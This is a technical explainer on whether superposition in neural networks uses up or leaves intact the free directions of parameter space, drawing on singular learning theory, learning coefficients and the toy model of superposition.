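# Does superposition use up or create degenerate directions in neural network parameter space?

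## Superposition, free directions and how to count them

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. Researchers usually describe what they find inside trained networks in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents or uses, such as "this text is in French". A network often represents a feature as a direction in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the outputs of a layer's neurons. When a network represents or computes more features than a layer has neurons or dimensions, its features are in superposition.

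Other work studies how much the parameters themselves can change without raising the loss. Near a trained solution, they can usually do so along some directions in parameter space, which are called free directions. Degeneracy is the extent to which many parameter settings near a solution do equally well, so more free directions mean more degeneracy.

Superposition, which packs many features into few dimensions, might use up free directions, because every stored feature brings weights that have to keep their values. It might instead leave them intact, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with one another. Or the packing itself might matter little, and the number of free directions used up might depend on what the network computes. The steps of these three arguments are spread across papers that mostly do not address one another.

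Interest in the question comes largely from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. According to the theory, among settings that fit the data equally well, Bayesian learning eventually places most of its probability near the most degenerate ones. This bias favours superposition if superposition creates degenerate directions, and works against it if superposition uses them up. The answer therefore bears on which solutions training may favour, though results about Bayesian learning are only weak evidence about ordinary training.

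### The toy model of superposition

Many of the exact results concern one small network, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built to show that superposition happens at all. The notation here follows Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. The input x is a list of c feature values between 0 and 1. A matrix W with r rows and c columns, where r is smaller than c, squeezes the input into r numbers. The same matrix, transposed, expands them back to c numbers. The network then adds a list of biases b and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is

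ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

and training pushes it to match the input. With six features and two dimensions there are twelve weights and six biases, eighteen parameters in all.

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. A space of r dimensions holds at most r mutually perpendicular directions, so if the network stores more than r features, some of their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, the unwanted effect of one feature on another. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026), gives the example of five features arranged as a regular pentagon in the plane. When two neighbouring features are both fully active, the reading for the first is 1.31 instead of 1 because it includes part of the second.

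Elhage and colleagues showed that without the ReLU, storing more than r features never lowers the model's loss, because the penalty for overlapping pairs outweighs the benefit of representing more features. With the ReLU, storing more can lower the loss if features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs. Almost every input then has at most one active feature. If that feature's direction has a negative overlap with another's, the other feature's reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the overlap causes no error. A negative bias can cancel small positive overlaps in the same way. In their experiment with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs stored only the two most important features, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair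 pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. A network can store the first feature exactly and always output 0 for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it can store the difference between the two features and read a positive value as the first and a negative value as the second. This fails only when both are active, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. That happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, so the expected error is 2p². At p = 0.01, the first method's error is 0.01 and the second's is 0.0002, which is fifty times smaller. (Guessing the dropped feature's average value instead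 of zero lowers the first error only to 0.0099.) All of the error from packing comes from co-activation, when two features are active on the same input. Chen and colleagues study the extreme case in which exactly one feature is active on every input, so co-activation never happens.

The toy model only stores and recovers features. Real networks also have to compute new features from old ones, and doing this for more features than there are neurons is called computation in superposition. Elhage and colleagues gave an early example, a small network that computes the absolute values of more inputs than it has neurons. More recently, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a layer of 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Training on the mean fourth power of the error, which penalizes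 large errors more than the usual squared error does, produced a network that appears to compute all 100. According to Shi and colleagues, each feature in this network uses 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features.

Computing features can take many more neurons than storing them. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of networks that compute the logical AND of pairs of inputs, cites a result of Adler and Shavit. Computing m such outputs takes on the order of √m neurons, times a logarithmic factor, while representing m features can take as few as log m. For a million features, √m is 1,000 and log₂ m is about 20. An argument about free directions that holds for stored features may therefore fail for computed ones.

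### Free directions and the Hessian

A simple landscape with free directions has three parameters and the loss L = w₁². The loss is lowest when w₁ = 0, whatever the values of w₂ and w₃, so the solutions form a plane with two free directions. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* and point to similar freedoms in real networks. For instance, doubling all the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halving all the weights coming out doesn't change what the network does. In the toy model, rotating all the columns of W together leaves WᵀW unchanged, and the output depends on W only through that product. In two dimensions, every solution that stores anything therefore has at least one free direction.

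The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is the standard tool for finding free directions. At a minimum, it measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. A direction with zero curvature is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. The rank of the Hessian is the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature, so for L = w₁² the rank is 1. If the loss is a sum of squared terms, one for each parameter that affects it, the rank is the number of those parameters.

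In neural networks, the Hessian can suggest more free directions than there are. With a single parameter and L = w⁴, the second derivative at zero vanishes, so the Hessian has rank 0, as it would if w were free. Yet any movement away from zero raises the loss, though very slowly at first. With two parameters and L = w₁²w₂², the loss is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin. The Hessian there again has rank 0, which suggests that both directions are free. Each is free on its own, but moving along both at once raises the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues call such free directions interacting. The solutions form a one-dimensional cross rather than the plane that the Hessian's rank suggests.

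### Counting by volume

Singular learning theory avoids the difficulty by measuring volume. Within a bounded region around the solution, V(ε) is the volume of parameter settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. The rate at which V(ε) shrinks with ε measures how many parameters the loss constrains.

Suppose first that the loss is locally quadratic, L = a₁w₁² + … + a_k w_k², so that it pins k of the N parameters. To keep the loss below ε, each pinned parameter must stay within about √ε of its best value, while the others can range over the whole region. The volume of parameter space with loss below ε is therefore a constant times (√ε)^k = ε^(k/2). The exponent k/2, half the number of pinned parameters, is the learning coefficient λ. The curvatures a₁ to a_k, which measure how firmly each parameter is pinned, affect only the constant and not λ.

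The general definition keeps the exponent and drops the assumption of a quadratic. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's global quantity to the neighbourhood of a single solution. For small ε the volume there behaves like

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where C is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is usually of secondary importance. Halving the tolerance ε shrinks the volume by a factor of about 2^λ, so λ is also the number of extra bits that it takes to specify the low-loss region when the tolerance halves. A lower λ means more degeneracy.

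For L = w⁴, the loss stays below ε when w is between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. For the crossing valleys, on a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both parameters, the area where the loss stays below ε is 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε). The exponent is 1/2, the same as for a single pinned parameter. The crossing adds only the logarithmic factor, which corresponds to a multiplicity of 2.

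2λ can be compared directly with the number of parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues call it the effective parameter count (strictly, they apply the name to a refined version of λ defined below). The doubling has a basis in statistics, where a standard criterion for choosing between models penalizes each model for its number of parameters. Watanabe showed that for singular models the correct penalty uses 2λ instead.

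| Loss near the minimum | Parameters | Rank of the Hessian | λ | Effective parameter count 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| w₁², with w₂ and w₃ free | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The count need not be a whole number. A quartic parameter counts as half a parameter because, on a logarithmic scale, its permitted range shrinks half as fast as a quadratic parameter's. The rank of the Hessian can be less than 2λ but cannot exceed it.

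Mathematicians have exact values of λ only for special cases, including deep linear networks, which have no ReLU or other nonlinearity between their layers, and several solutions of the toy model. For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. They add noise to the parameters while keeping them close to the solution, then measure how much the loss rises on average. A small rise indicates a low λ.

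### Same function, nearly the same function

Using training loss to count free directions can be misleading. Unless a network fits its data perfectly, nearby parameter settings can reach the same average loss by doing slightly worse on some inputs and slightly better on others, so directions that change the network's function get counted as free. Also, λ is meaningful only at a minimum, and developers often stop training before the network reaches one.

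Bushnaq and colleagues deal with both problems by changing the loss used for counting, while leaving the loss used for training alone. Take the trained network, with parameters θ*, as a reference. The behavioural loss of any other setting θ is the average, over the n inputs x in the training data, of the squared difference between the two networks' outputs:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

Behavioural loss is zero at θ* by construction, so the reference network is always at a minimum, however badly trained it is. A parameter setting with zero behavioural loss gives the same output as the reference on every training input, which is a stricter condition than having the same average loss. The value of λ is therefore at least as high for behavioural loss as for training loss. The comparison covers only inputs in the dataset, so two settings can count as the same function and still disagree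 on other inputs.

There remains the limit of vanishing ε. Taken literally, λ describes settings that come arbitrarily close to the minimum, whereas a trained network is at best an algorithm plus some noise left over from unfinished training. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define the coefficient at a chosen loss scale ε, the size of loss increase that one treats as negligible:

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε) / dε

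This is the local exponent of the volume, which is the slope of log V against log ε. The effective parameter count at scale ε is 2λ(ε), computed with the behavioural loss.

A one-parameter example shows how much the scale matters. Let L = c²w² + w⁴, where c is now a small positive constant and not a number of features. The two terms both equal c⁴ at |w| = c, so the crossover in the loss is at about ε = c⁴. When ε is well above c⁴, the quartic term dominates, the volume is about 2ε^(1/4) and λ(ε) is 1/4. When ε is well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, the volume is about 2√ε/c and λ(ε) is 1/2.

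Bushnaq and colleagues, who devised the example, print the crossover as c^(1/4) and the volume at small ε as 2√ε/c². Both appear to be slips, and neither affects the two limiting values of λ. Solving for the exact range of w settles the matter, because it gives

λ(ε) = ¼ · (1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴))

With c = 0.1, the crossover c⁴ is 0.0001, far below c^(1/4), which is about 0.56. At ε = 0.01, which lies between the two, the formula gives 0.26, still close to the quartic value. It reaches 0.495 only at about ε = 0.000001. The same parameter in the same network therefore counts as roughly half a parameter at the coarser scale and as a whole one at the finer scale. Interference between rare features is also a small term in the loss, so whether superposition uses up free directions can depend on ε, and researchers have no agreed rule for choosing ε.

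### Degeneracy and what training selects

For Bayesian learning the link from λ to selection is a theorem. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and reweights it by how well each setting predicts the data. After n data points, the weight that falls on the neighbourhood of a solution depends, to leading order, on the sum

n · (loss) + λ · log n

and the solution with the smaller sum gets more of the probability. Between two solutions with equal loss, the more degenerate one wins by a factor that grows as n raised to the difference in λ. If the two values differ by 1, then a thousand times more data multiplies the odds by a thousand. Between solutions with unequal loss, the first term grows faster than the second and the lower loss prevails in the end. Degeneracy decides among equals, and with little data it can also outweigh a moderate difference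 in fit. Watanabe proved as well that, if the model can represent the truth exactly, the expected error on new data is about λ/n, so the favoured solutions are also the ones that generalise best.

Developers instead train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss downhill, estimating it at each step from a small batch of data. Levine's survey, dated September 2026, calls it "a central open question" whether gradient descent selects the same solutions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but describes its relation to SGD as a conjecture.

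Some evidence favours the conjecture. Lau and colleagues found that training an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum led to lower estimates of λ and better test accuracy, even though most of the runs drove the training loss to zero. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues saw SGD pass through a series of plateaus, with the estimated λ jumping up at each drop in the loss. Under the Bayesian formula, the top-ranked solution also shifts from simple and inaccurate to complex and accurate as data accumulate. The jumps in λ also mean that training moves to less degenerate solutions whenever this improves accuracy enough.

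The strongest theoretical support comes from Larsson (2026), *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, which studies gradient descent with added random noise of equal strength in every direction, in the limit of small learning rates. The analysis suggests a process that moves randomly along the set of minimum-loss solutions and enters increasingly degenerate parts of it. The pull toward these parts grows without bound as the process approaches them. Larsson has not proved that the actual dynamics converge to this process. The results also require real analyticity, a smoothness property that networks with ReLUs generally lack.

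The assumption of equal noise matters too, because the noise in SGD comes from the data. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports experiments on models with one and two parameters. In these models the noise near a minimum is proportional to the Hessian, so it vanishes in the directions where the loss is flat. One landscape had a valley of solutions leading to a more degenerate point. When the valley walls were quadratic, noise across the valley kept the parameters moving and SGD reached that point, as a Bayesian learner would. When the walls were flatter than quadratic, SGD stopped partway, although no barrier blocked it. These models are much simpler than a real network, but they show that SGD does not always find the most degenerate solution available.

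A related debate concerns volume but does not involve λ. According to the volume hypothesis, the parameter settings that fit the training data and generalise well occupy far more volume than those that fit it and generalise badly, so almost any search method would find them. Earlier tests gave conflicting results, which Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, attribute to the amount of data. They estimated the volumes directly in networks with two-valued weights trained on 30, 300 and 600 images. The advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank as the number of images grew. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) contains proofs that, for a simpler class of models called matrix factorisations, the hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with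 its width.

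## The argument that each added feature uses up free directions

When a network starts to represent another feature, some parameters that had no effect on its output must begin to affect it, because otherwise the output could not depend on the feature. Superposition puts more features into the same parameters, so on this view it leaves fewer parameters free to vary.

### Independent gradients

The most general version of the argument needs only calculus. In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022), Hebbar considers a network with one output number and a fixed set of training inputs. For each input x, let g(x) be the list of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, which Hebbar calls the behavioural gradient. A small step δ in parameter space changes the output on x by about g(x)·δ, so the output stays the same, to first order, only if δ is perpendicular to g(x). Each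 input therefore removes at most one flat direction, and it removes none if its gradient is a linear combination of the gradients of other inputs. With 20 parameters and four inputs, 16 flat directions remain if the four gradients are independent, and 17 remain if only three are.

The Hessian gives the same count. Near the reference network, the behavioural loss is approximately

L_B(θ* + δ) ≈ (1/n) Σ (g(x)·δ)²

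where the sum runs over the n inputs. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the flat directions are exactly the steps perpendicular to every gradient. Apart from a factor of 2, the Hessian of this expression is a Gram matrix, which is a table of inner products. Its entry for parameters i and j is the average, over the inputs, of the output's derivative with respect to i times its derivative with respect to j. Each parameter thus has a gradient function, which gives the output's sensitivity to that parameter on every input. The rank of the Hessian is the number of linearly independent gradient functions.

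A model with three parameters shows how a feature can use up a direction. Let u and v be two properties of the input that vary independently and are each either 0 or 1, and let the output be

f(x) = w₁u + w₂v + w₃(u + v)

The gradient functions are u, v and u + v. The third is the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2 and one direction is flat. Raising w₁ and w₂ by some amount and lowering w₃ by the same amount does not change the model's output. Replacing u + v with the product uv, which is 1 only when both properties are present, gives the model a feature that it could not build from the other two. The rank rises to 3 and the flat direction disappears, although the number of parameters is the same.

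The loss pins at least as many parameters as there are independent gradients, because the rank of the Hessian cannot exceed the effective parameter count 2λ. Counting independent gradients can still miss some of the directions that a network has used up, as an example adapted from one of Hebbar's footnotes shows. The example has three parameters and two inputs, and its outputs are the squared distances from the parameter setting to the points (−1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). At the origin the two gradients point in opposite directions, so the rank is 1 and two directions look free. Yet no other setting gives the same pair of outputs. Near the origin the behavioural loss is close to 4w₁² + (w₂² + w₃²)², and the effective parameter count is 2.

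### What survives Becker-Kahn's criticism

Spencer Becker-Kahn, commenting on Hebbar's essay, pointed out that the step from gradients to the Hessian needs more conditions than the essay stated. Differentiating the loss twice produces a second term, which multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs by the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. This term vanishes if the outputs themselves are at a minimum of the loss, which is generally not the case for a network that fits its data imperfectly. The remaining term is a plain Gram matrix only for squared error and similar losses. Becker-Kahn accepted that for squared error at a minimum, the rank of the Hessian equals the rank of the matrix of gradients.

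The behavioural loss avoids these problems because it is a squared error that is zero at the reference network. The ranks are also equal for any other loss that curves upwards in every output direction, since such a loss changes the sizes of the nonzero eigenvalues but not their number.

Becker-Kahn's broader criticism is harder to answer. The derivation uses only standard facts about smooth functions, and Becker-Kahn thought it would be surprising if these alone led to a non-trivial observation about deep learning. The three-parameter example works because its output is linear in the parameters, so each gradient function is the feature that the parameter multiplies. In a deep network, a gradient function also depends on everything between the weight and the output. The network has one gradient function per parameter, however many features it represents, and the derivation doesn't imply that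 representing one more feature makes one more of these functions independent.

Hebbar proposed that representing an additional feature should make more of a network's gradients independent. If two inputs produce identical activations in some layer, their gradients agree for every weight after that layer, which makes linear dependence more likely. A network that represents an additional feature can distinguish inputs that it previously merged. Becker-Kahn replied that merging inputs may well cause low rank, but that low rank can have other causes. To show that a feature uses up directions, one has to show that it makes more gradients independent, which requires facts about the network's layers.

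### Filling a layer

Bushnaq and colleagues show that, in a fully connected network, the gradient for a single weight is the product of the activation of the neuron the weight comes from and the sensitivity of the output to the total input of the neuron it goes to. Any linear relation among the activations of a layer therefore carries over to the gradients.

Suppose the activation of neuron 3 equals the sum of the activations of neurons 1 and 2 on every training input. Lowering the weight from neuron 3 to any neuron in the next layer, and raising that neuron's weights from neurons 1 and 2 by the same amount, leaves its total input unchanged. Each such linear relation provides one free direction for every neuron in the next layer, and the parameters can move along all of these directions at once without raising the loss. If the activations of a 100-neuron layer span only 60 dimensions, and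 the next layer also has 100 neurons, then the 10,000-dimensional space of weights between them has 40 × 100 = 4,000 free directions.

Superposition can remove these free directions. If the activations are sums of feature directions, a network that represents 60 features can fill at most 60 of the layer's 100 dimensions. If it represents several hundred features that point in different directions, its activations will usually fill all 100, and the 4,000 free directions disappear. Bushnaq and colleagues establish the count, but applying it to superposition is this report's inference.

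This argument applies only until a layer's activations fill its space, which 100 features with independent directions already do. The 101st feature is the first that the layer cannot store without superposition, and adding it uses up no more free directions of this kind. Superposition also doesn't have to fill the space. A network could pack 100 features into 60 dimensions and keep all 4,000 free directions. Low-dimensional activations therefore show that representing more features can use up free directions, but much of that loss can happen before superposition begins.

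Activations rarely satisfy a linear relation exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues treat a dimension as missing at loss scale ε if the typical size of the activations along it is below about √ε, so a weak or rare feature may not count as filling a dimension.

### Breaking up synchronised neurons

Pairs of synchronised neurons are another source of free directions. Bushnaq and colleagues call two ReLU neurons synchronised if they are on for exactly the same training inputs. The ReLU passes both values through unchanged when the neurons are on and outputs zero for both when they are off, so the pair acts like two linear neurons with a shared switch. Replacing the two neurons with two different positive mixtures of them, and adjusting the outgoing weights to undo the mixing, therefore keeps the network's outputs on the training data the same.

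A group of s synchronised neurons has s² free directions in this way if their incoming weights are linearly independent. This count includes the one scaling direction that each ReLU neuron has on its own. Twelve neurons in three synchronised groups of four have 3 × 16 = 48 free directions. If each of the twelve is on for a different set of inputs, only the twelve scaling directions remain.

Packing tends to break up groups of neurons that are on for the same inputs. Four neurons that all respond to the same single feature form such a group and together provide 16 free directions. If the network reuses them so that each serves a different set of features, each is on for a different set of inputs, leaving only four free directions. The 50-neuron network that computes the ReLU of 100 features reuses its neurons in this way. If no two of them are on for exactly the same inputs, only the 50 scalings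 remain from this source.

Adding features can still make neurons lose synchrony after superposition has begun, whereas it can no longer use up spare dimensions in the layer, so here the argument does apply to packing itself. But a layer always keeps at least one free direction per neuron, and a network with a single dedicated neuron for each feature may already be at that minimum. The number of free directions that packing removes this way therefore depends on what the neurons would otherwise be doing. The loss of synchrony can also be partial. Neurons that disagree on only a few inputs remain nearly interchangeable, because mixing them raises the loss only slightly.

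### The price of a sixth feature

These are only tendencies, but in the toy model the free directions can be counted exactly. Chen and colleagues counted them for the version with six features and two dimensions, which has 18 parameters. Some solutions are regular polygons, in which each corner is the direction of a stored feature. The pentagon stores five of the six features, and the hexagon stores all six. A variant of the pentagon, written 5⁺, has a positive output bias for the feature it does not store.

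| Solution | Features stored | λ | Parameters pinned (of 18) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 5 | 7 | 14 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺ | 5 | 8.5 | 17 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 8.5 | 17 | 0.04819 |

At all three solutions the loss is locally a sum of squares, so 2λ is the number of parameters the loss fixes. In the hexagon, it fixes the lengths of the six columns of W, the six biases and five of the angles between neighbouring columns. The sixth angle follows because the angles add up to 360°. That makes 17 fixed parameters, and the only freedom left is to rotate the whole figure.

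In the pentagon, the loss fixes five lengths, five biases and four angles, for a total of 14 quantities. The rotation, the two coordinates of the sixth column and the sixth bias are free. If the sixth bias is below about −0.28, for instance, the sixth column can be any vector shorter than about 0.24. The negative biases then cancel the small overlaps between this column and the others, so no output changes. Chen and colleagues give a looser limit on the length in an informal guide to these solutions, but a column that long can change the output for a stored feature. Storing the sixth feature uses up three free directions because it fixes one more length, bias and angle.

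Neither solution fits the data perfectly, so the Gram-matrix argument does not apply directly to the training loss, and Chen and colleagues used the full Hessian instead. The behavioural loss gives the same totals because every free movement just described leaves the outputs on the training inputs unchanged, while the lengths, biases and angles all affect those outputs.

The price is the same for the other polygons that they could solve. For k stored features, with k from five to eight, λ is (3k − 1)/2, so each further feature pins three more parameters. The benefit, on the other hand, shrinks. With eight features in the input, their formulas give these losses:

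| Features stored (of 8) | Parameters pinned (of 24) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 0.1349 |
| 6 | 17 | 0.1195 |
| 7 | 20 | 0.1145 |
| 8 | 23 | 0.1155 |

Going from five features to six lowers the loss by about 0.015, and from six to seven by only 0.005. Going from seven to eight uses up another three directions and makes the fit slightly worse.

### When the sixth feature pays for itself

Each of the hexagon's three extra parameters adds half of log n to a Bayesian learner's complexity penalty because, as Levine explains, n data points locate an ordinary parameter only to within about 1/√n. The hexagon's penalty is therefore larger than the pentagon's by 1.5 log n, or about 9.6 at n = 600, and the learner prefers the hexagon only if its lower loss makes up for this difference.

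Chen and colleagues also include a constant of about 2.75, because their starting distribution favours small weights and the hexagon's are larger. According to their formula, the hexagon overtakes the pentagon when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

where 0.02055 is the difference in loss. The solution is n = 601. They then drew samples from the posterior distribution, which is the learner's distribution over parameter settings after seeing the data, and found that the most common solution switched from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 data points. If the sixth feature pinned no extra parameters, the same equation would put the switch at about n = 134. Most of the predicted delay therefore comes from the cost in directions.

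The agreement is encouraging, but it holds only if Chen and colleagues' sampler used the same scaling as their loss figures. Those figures omit the factor of one half that their printed probability model puts in front of the squared error. Including it would move the predicted switch to about n = 1,300. The coefficients λ would stay the same, since multiplying a loss by a constant does not change them.

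In Chen and colleagues' experiments, some SGD runs moved from a square to the pentagon, and some went on from the pentagon to 5⁺, but none moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that this last step may be possible but improbable. Either way, the experiment supports the claim that a Bayesian learner gives up free directions to represent the sixth feature, but it leaves open whether this loss influences SGD.

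### Constraints without features

The number of stored features does not determine how many parameters a solution constrains. The 5⁺ solution stores the same five features as the ordinary pentagon, and its sixth column is zero, so its output carries no information about how strongly the sixth feature is active. Yet it constrains as many parameters as the hexagon, which stores six features.

The ordinary pentagon and 5⁺ differ in the sixth bias. In the pentagon this bias is negative, so the sixth output is always zero and the exact value of the bias doesn't matter. In 5⁺ the bias is 1/12, which is the sixth feature's average value, since the feature is active on one input in six with an average strength of one half. Outputting the average instead of zero lowers the loss from 0.06874 to 0.06180, but only if the bias has the right value. The sixth column is also fixed at zero, because the sixth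 output is now positive and the ReLU no longer removes small contributions from the other features, so any nonzero column raises the loss. One bias and two coordinates that were free in the pentagon are therefore fixed in 5⁺.

The hexagon and 5⁺ therefore use up the same three directions, the hexagon to store a feature and 5⁺ to output a constant. Degeneracy falls when particular parameters have to meet a requirement on the output. Storing a feature usually creates such requirements, but other improvements in accuracy can create as many.

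The square, which stores four features as two opposite pairs, is harder to analyse because its loss has different second derivatives depending on the direction of approach. When the input has six features, Chen and colleagues have no exact value of λ for the square, only a sampling estimate of about 5.3. This is well below the pentagon's exact value of 7, as expected if the fifth feature also used up directions. But the estimates are rough. The same method gave 7.7 for the pentagon and 9.9 for 5⁺, whose exact value is 8.5.

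A direct count of the square's free directions suggests the opposite. All four of its stored features have a bias of exactly zero, so nothing cancels small overlaps. A nonzero unused column would overlap with at least one stored feature and leak into that feature's output. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps both unused columns at zero, and only the rotation and the two unused biases remain free. The loss rises quadratically in the other fifteen directions, which would make λ equal to 7.5. On this count, moving from four stored features to five frees one direction instead of using up three, because the pentagon's negative biases let its unused column vary somewhat without raising the loss.

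The conflict with the estimate may come from the sampling. Chen and colleagues report that at solutions with high loss, the sampler can move to solutions with lower loss, which lowers the estimate. They discarded the runs in which this clearly happened, so it may not explain the whole gap. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the claim that each added feature uses up three free directions is well supported only from the pentagon to the octagon.

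All of these polygons, including the square, store more than two features in two dimensions, so they are already in superposition. The exact values therefore show only the effect of packing features more tightly once superposition has begun. Measuring the effect of entering superposition would require comparing a solution with two features at right angles to one in which features first overlap. For six input features, Chen and colleagues have only estimates for solutions with so few stored features.

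The values also depend on exactly one feature being active at a time. A follow-up project, *toy models of superposition 2*, reproduced the original results and tracked estimates of λ over a wide range of sparsities. Extending the exact results would be harder because finding a learning coefficient generally requires mathematical analysis specific to the model, as *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

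## The argument that rarely co-active features leave degeneracy intact

Two features that are each active on one input in a thousand will seldom be active on the same input. If they affect each other only when both are active, the weights that serve one can usually change without disturbing the other, even if the two features share neurons. On this view, free directions are lost only through interaction between features, so packing sparse features together uses up few of them.

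The mathematical part of the argument comes from Bushnaq and colleagues, who reason that a network made of separate modules tends to be more degenerate than one whose parts interact. They do not apply this to superposition, which would require treating rarely co-active features as nearly separate modules. That step is a reconstruction, not a published result.

### Free directions that combine or conflict

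Free directions add up only if moving along one leaves the others free. Suppose one part of a network has parameters a₁ and b₁, another part has a₂ and b₂, and the loss is a₁² + a₂². Both b₁ and b₂ are free, they can change together, and the effective parameter count is 2. Now let the parts interact, so that changing b₁ and b₂ together raises the loss:

L = a₁² + a₂² + b₁²b₂²

Either parameter can still vary freely while the other stays at zero, but the two can no longer vary together. The effective parameter count rises to 3.

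These counts follow from two exact rules in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024). For non-negative functions of separate variables, the learning coefficient of a sum is the sum of the coefficients, and the coefficient of a product is the smaller of the two. The term b₁²b₂² therefore has coefficient 1/2, and adding the 1/2 from each of a₁² and a₂² gives 3/2.

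The crossing-valleys loss w₁²w₂² has an effective parameter count of 1, all of it due to the conflict between the two free directions. Without that conflict, the loss would be zero everywhere. A conflict can also remove less than a whole direction. With w₁²w₂⁴, the count is 1/2, leaving one and a half of the two free directions. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, for a given set of free directions, the effective parameter count is lowest when none of them interact.

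### Separate modules and the links between them

Bushnaq and colleagues consider a network with two modules that take different inputs and produce different outputs. When the weights connecting the modules are all zero, the behavioural loss is one function of the first module's parameters plus another function of the second's. Their free directions then add, so a module with 30 free directions and a module with 20 have 50 in total.

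Now suppose some activations in the first module also affect the second. A change that leaves the first module's own output alone may still alter one of these mediating variables, and through it the second module's output. The only free directions in the first module that are certain not to conflict with those in the second are the ones that leave every mediating variable unchanged on every training input. To count them, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty to the first module's loss L₁:

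L₁(θ₁) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₓ (vᵢ(θ₁, x) − vᵢ(θ₁*, x))²

Here θ₁ stands for the first module's parameters, θ₁* for their values in the trained network, and v₁ to v_m for the mediating variables. Each mediating variable adds a term, which can raise the effective parameter count but never lower it. For example, if three mediating variables each rule out two directions, with no overlap, 24 of the first module's 30 directions remain.

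This count holds the connecting weights fixed, which can matter a lot even for a single neuron. Suppose a ReLU neuron in the first module receives a positive input x through a positive weight a and contributes abx to the module's output through a weight b. Doubling a and halving b leaves this contribution unchanged, which is the free direction that every ReLU neuron has. If the neuron also feeds the second module's output through a weight c, the same change with c fixed doubles the neuron's effect on that module, so the direction is no longer free.

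If c can change too, however, halving it restores the free direction. The loss fixes both ab and ac, even when c is zero, because ac must then stay at zero. This leaves the three parameters with one free direction whether or not the connection exists, so the connection uses up none in this example.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not count the directions that create or alter connections between modules, and they say that they cannot confidently conclude that more modular networks reliably have lower effective parameter counts. They claim that modularity goes with more degeneracy "all else equal". This could fail if modularity raises the effective parameter count in some other way, or if real networks have no modular solutions with low loss. They add that they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have an offsetting advantage.

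### The cost of a weak interaction

Connections also differ in strength. Suppose a mediating variable v affects the second module through a weight w. Changing v by δ then raises the loss by about w²δ², so v must stay within about √ε/w of its original value to keep the increase below ε. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the permitted change is 0.01 for w = 1, 0.1 for w = 0.1, and 1 for w = 0.01. If v only varies by about 1, the weakest of these connections does not restrict it.

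The strongest connection shrinks the range of v by a factor of 100 and the middle one by a factor of 10, which is half as much on a logarithmic scale. Bushnaq and colleagues express this as a formula. Compared with a full-strength interaction, one of strength w removes a fraction

1 − 2 · log w / log ε

of the free directions, for w between √ε and 1. Below √ε it removes none. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the fraction is 1 for w = 1, one half for w = 0.1 and zero for w = 0.01. They derive it by observing that a weak constraint at loss scale ε is equivalent to a full-strength constraint at the larger scale ε/w².

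The value of one half does not match Bushnaq and colleagues' own definition of the learning coefficient at a given loss scale, which is the slope of log volume against log ε. With w fixed at 0.1, the range of v is proportional to √ε at every loss scale below 0.01, so by that definition v counts as a whole pinned parameter at ε = 10⁻⁴. The two measures agree only if w shrinks as a fixed power of ε, which is how they write it. When the weights are fixed, the formula gives the share of volume lost on a logarithmic scale. The connection of strength 0.1 removes about 3.3 bits of volume, half of the roughly 6.6 bits that the full-strength connection removes.

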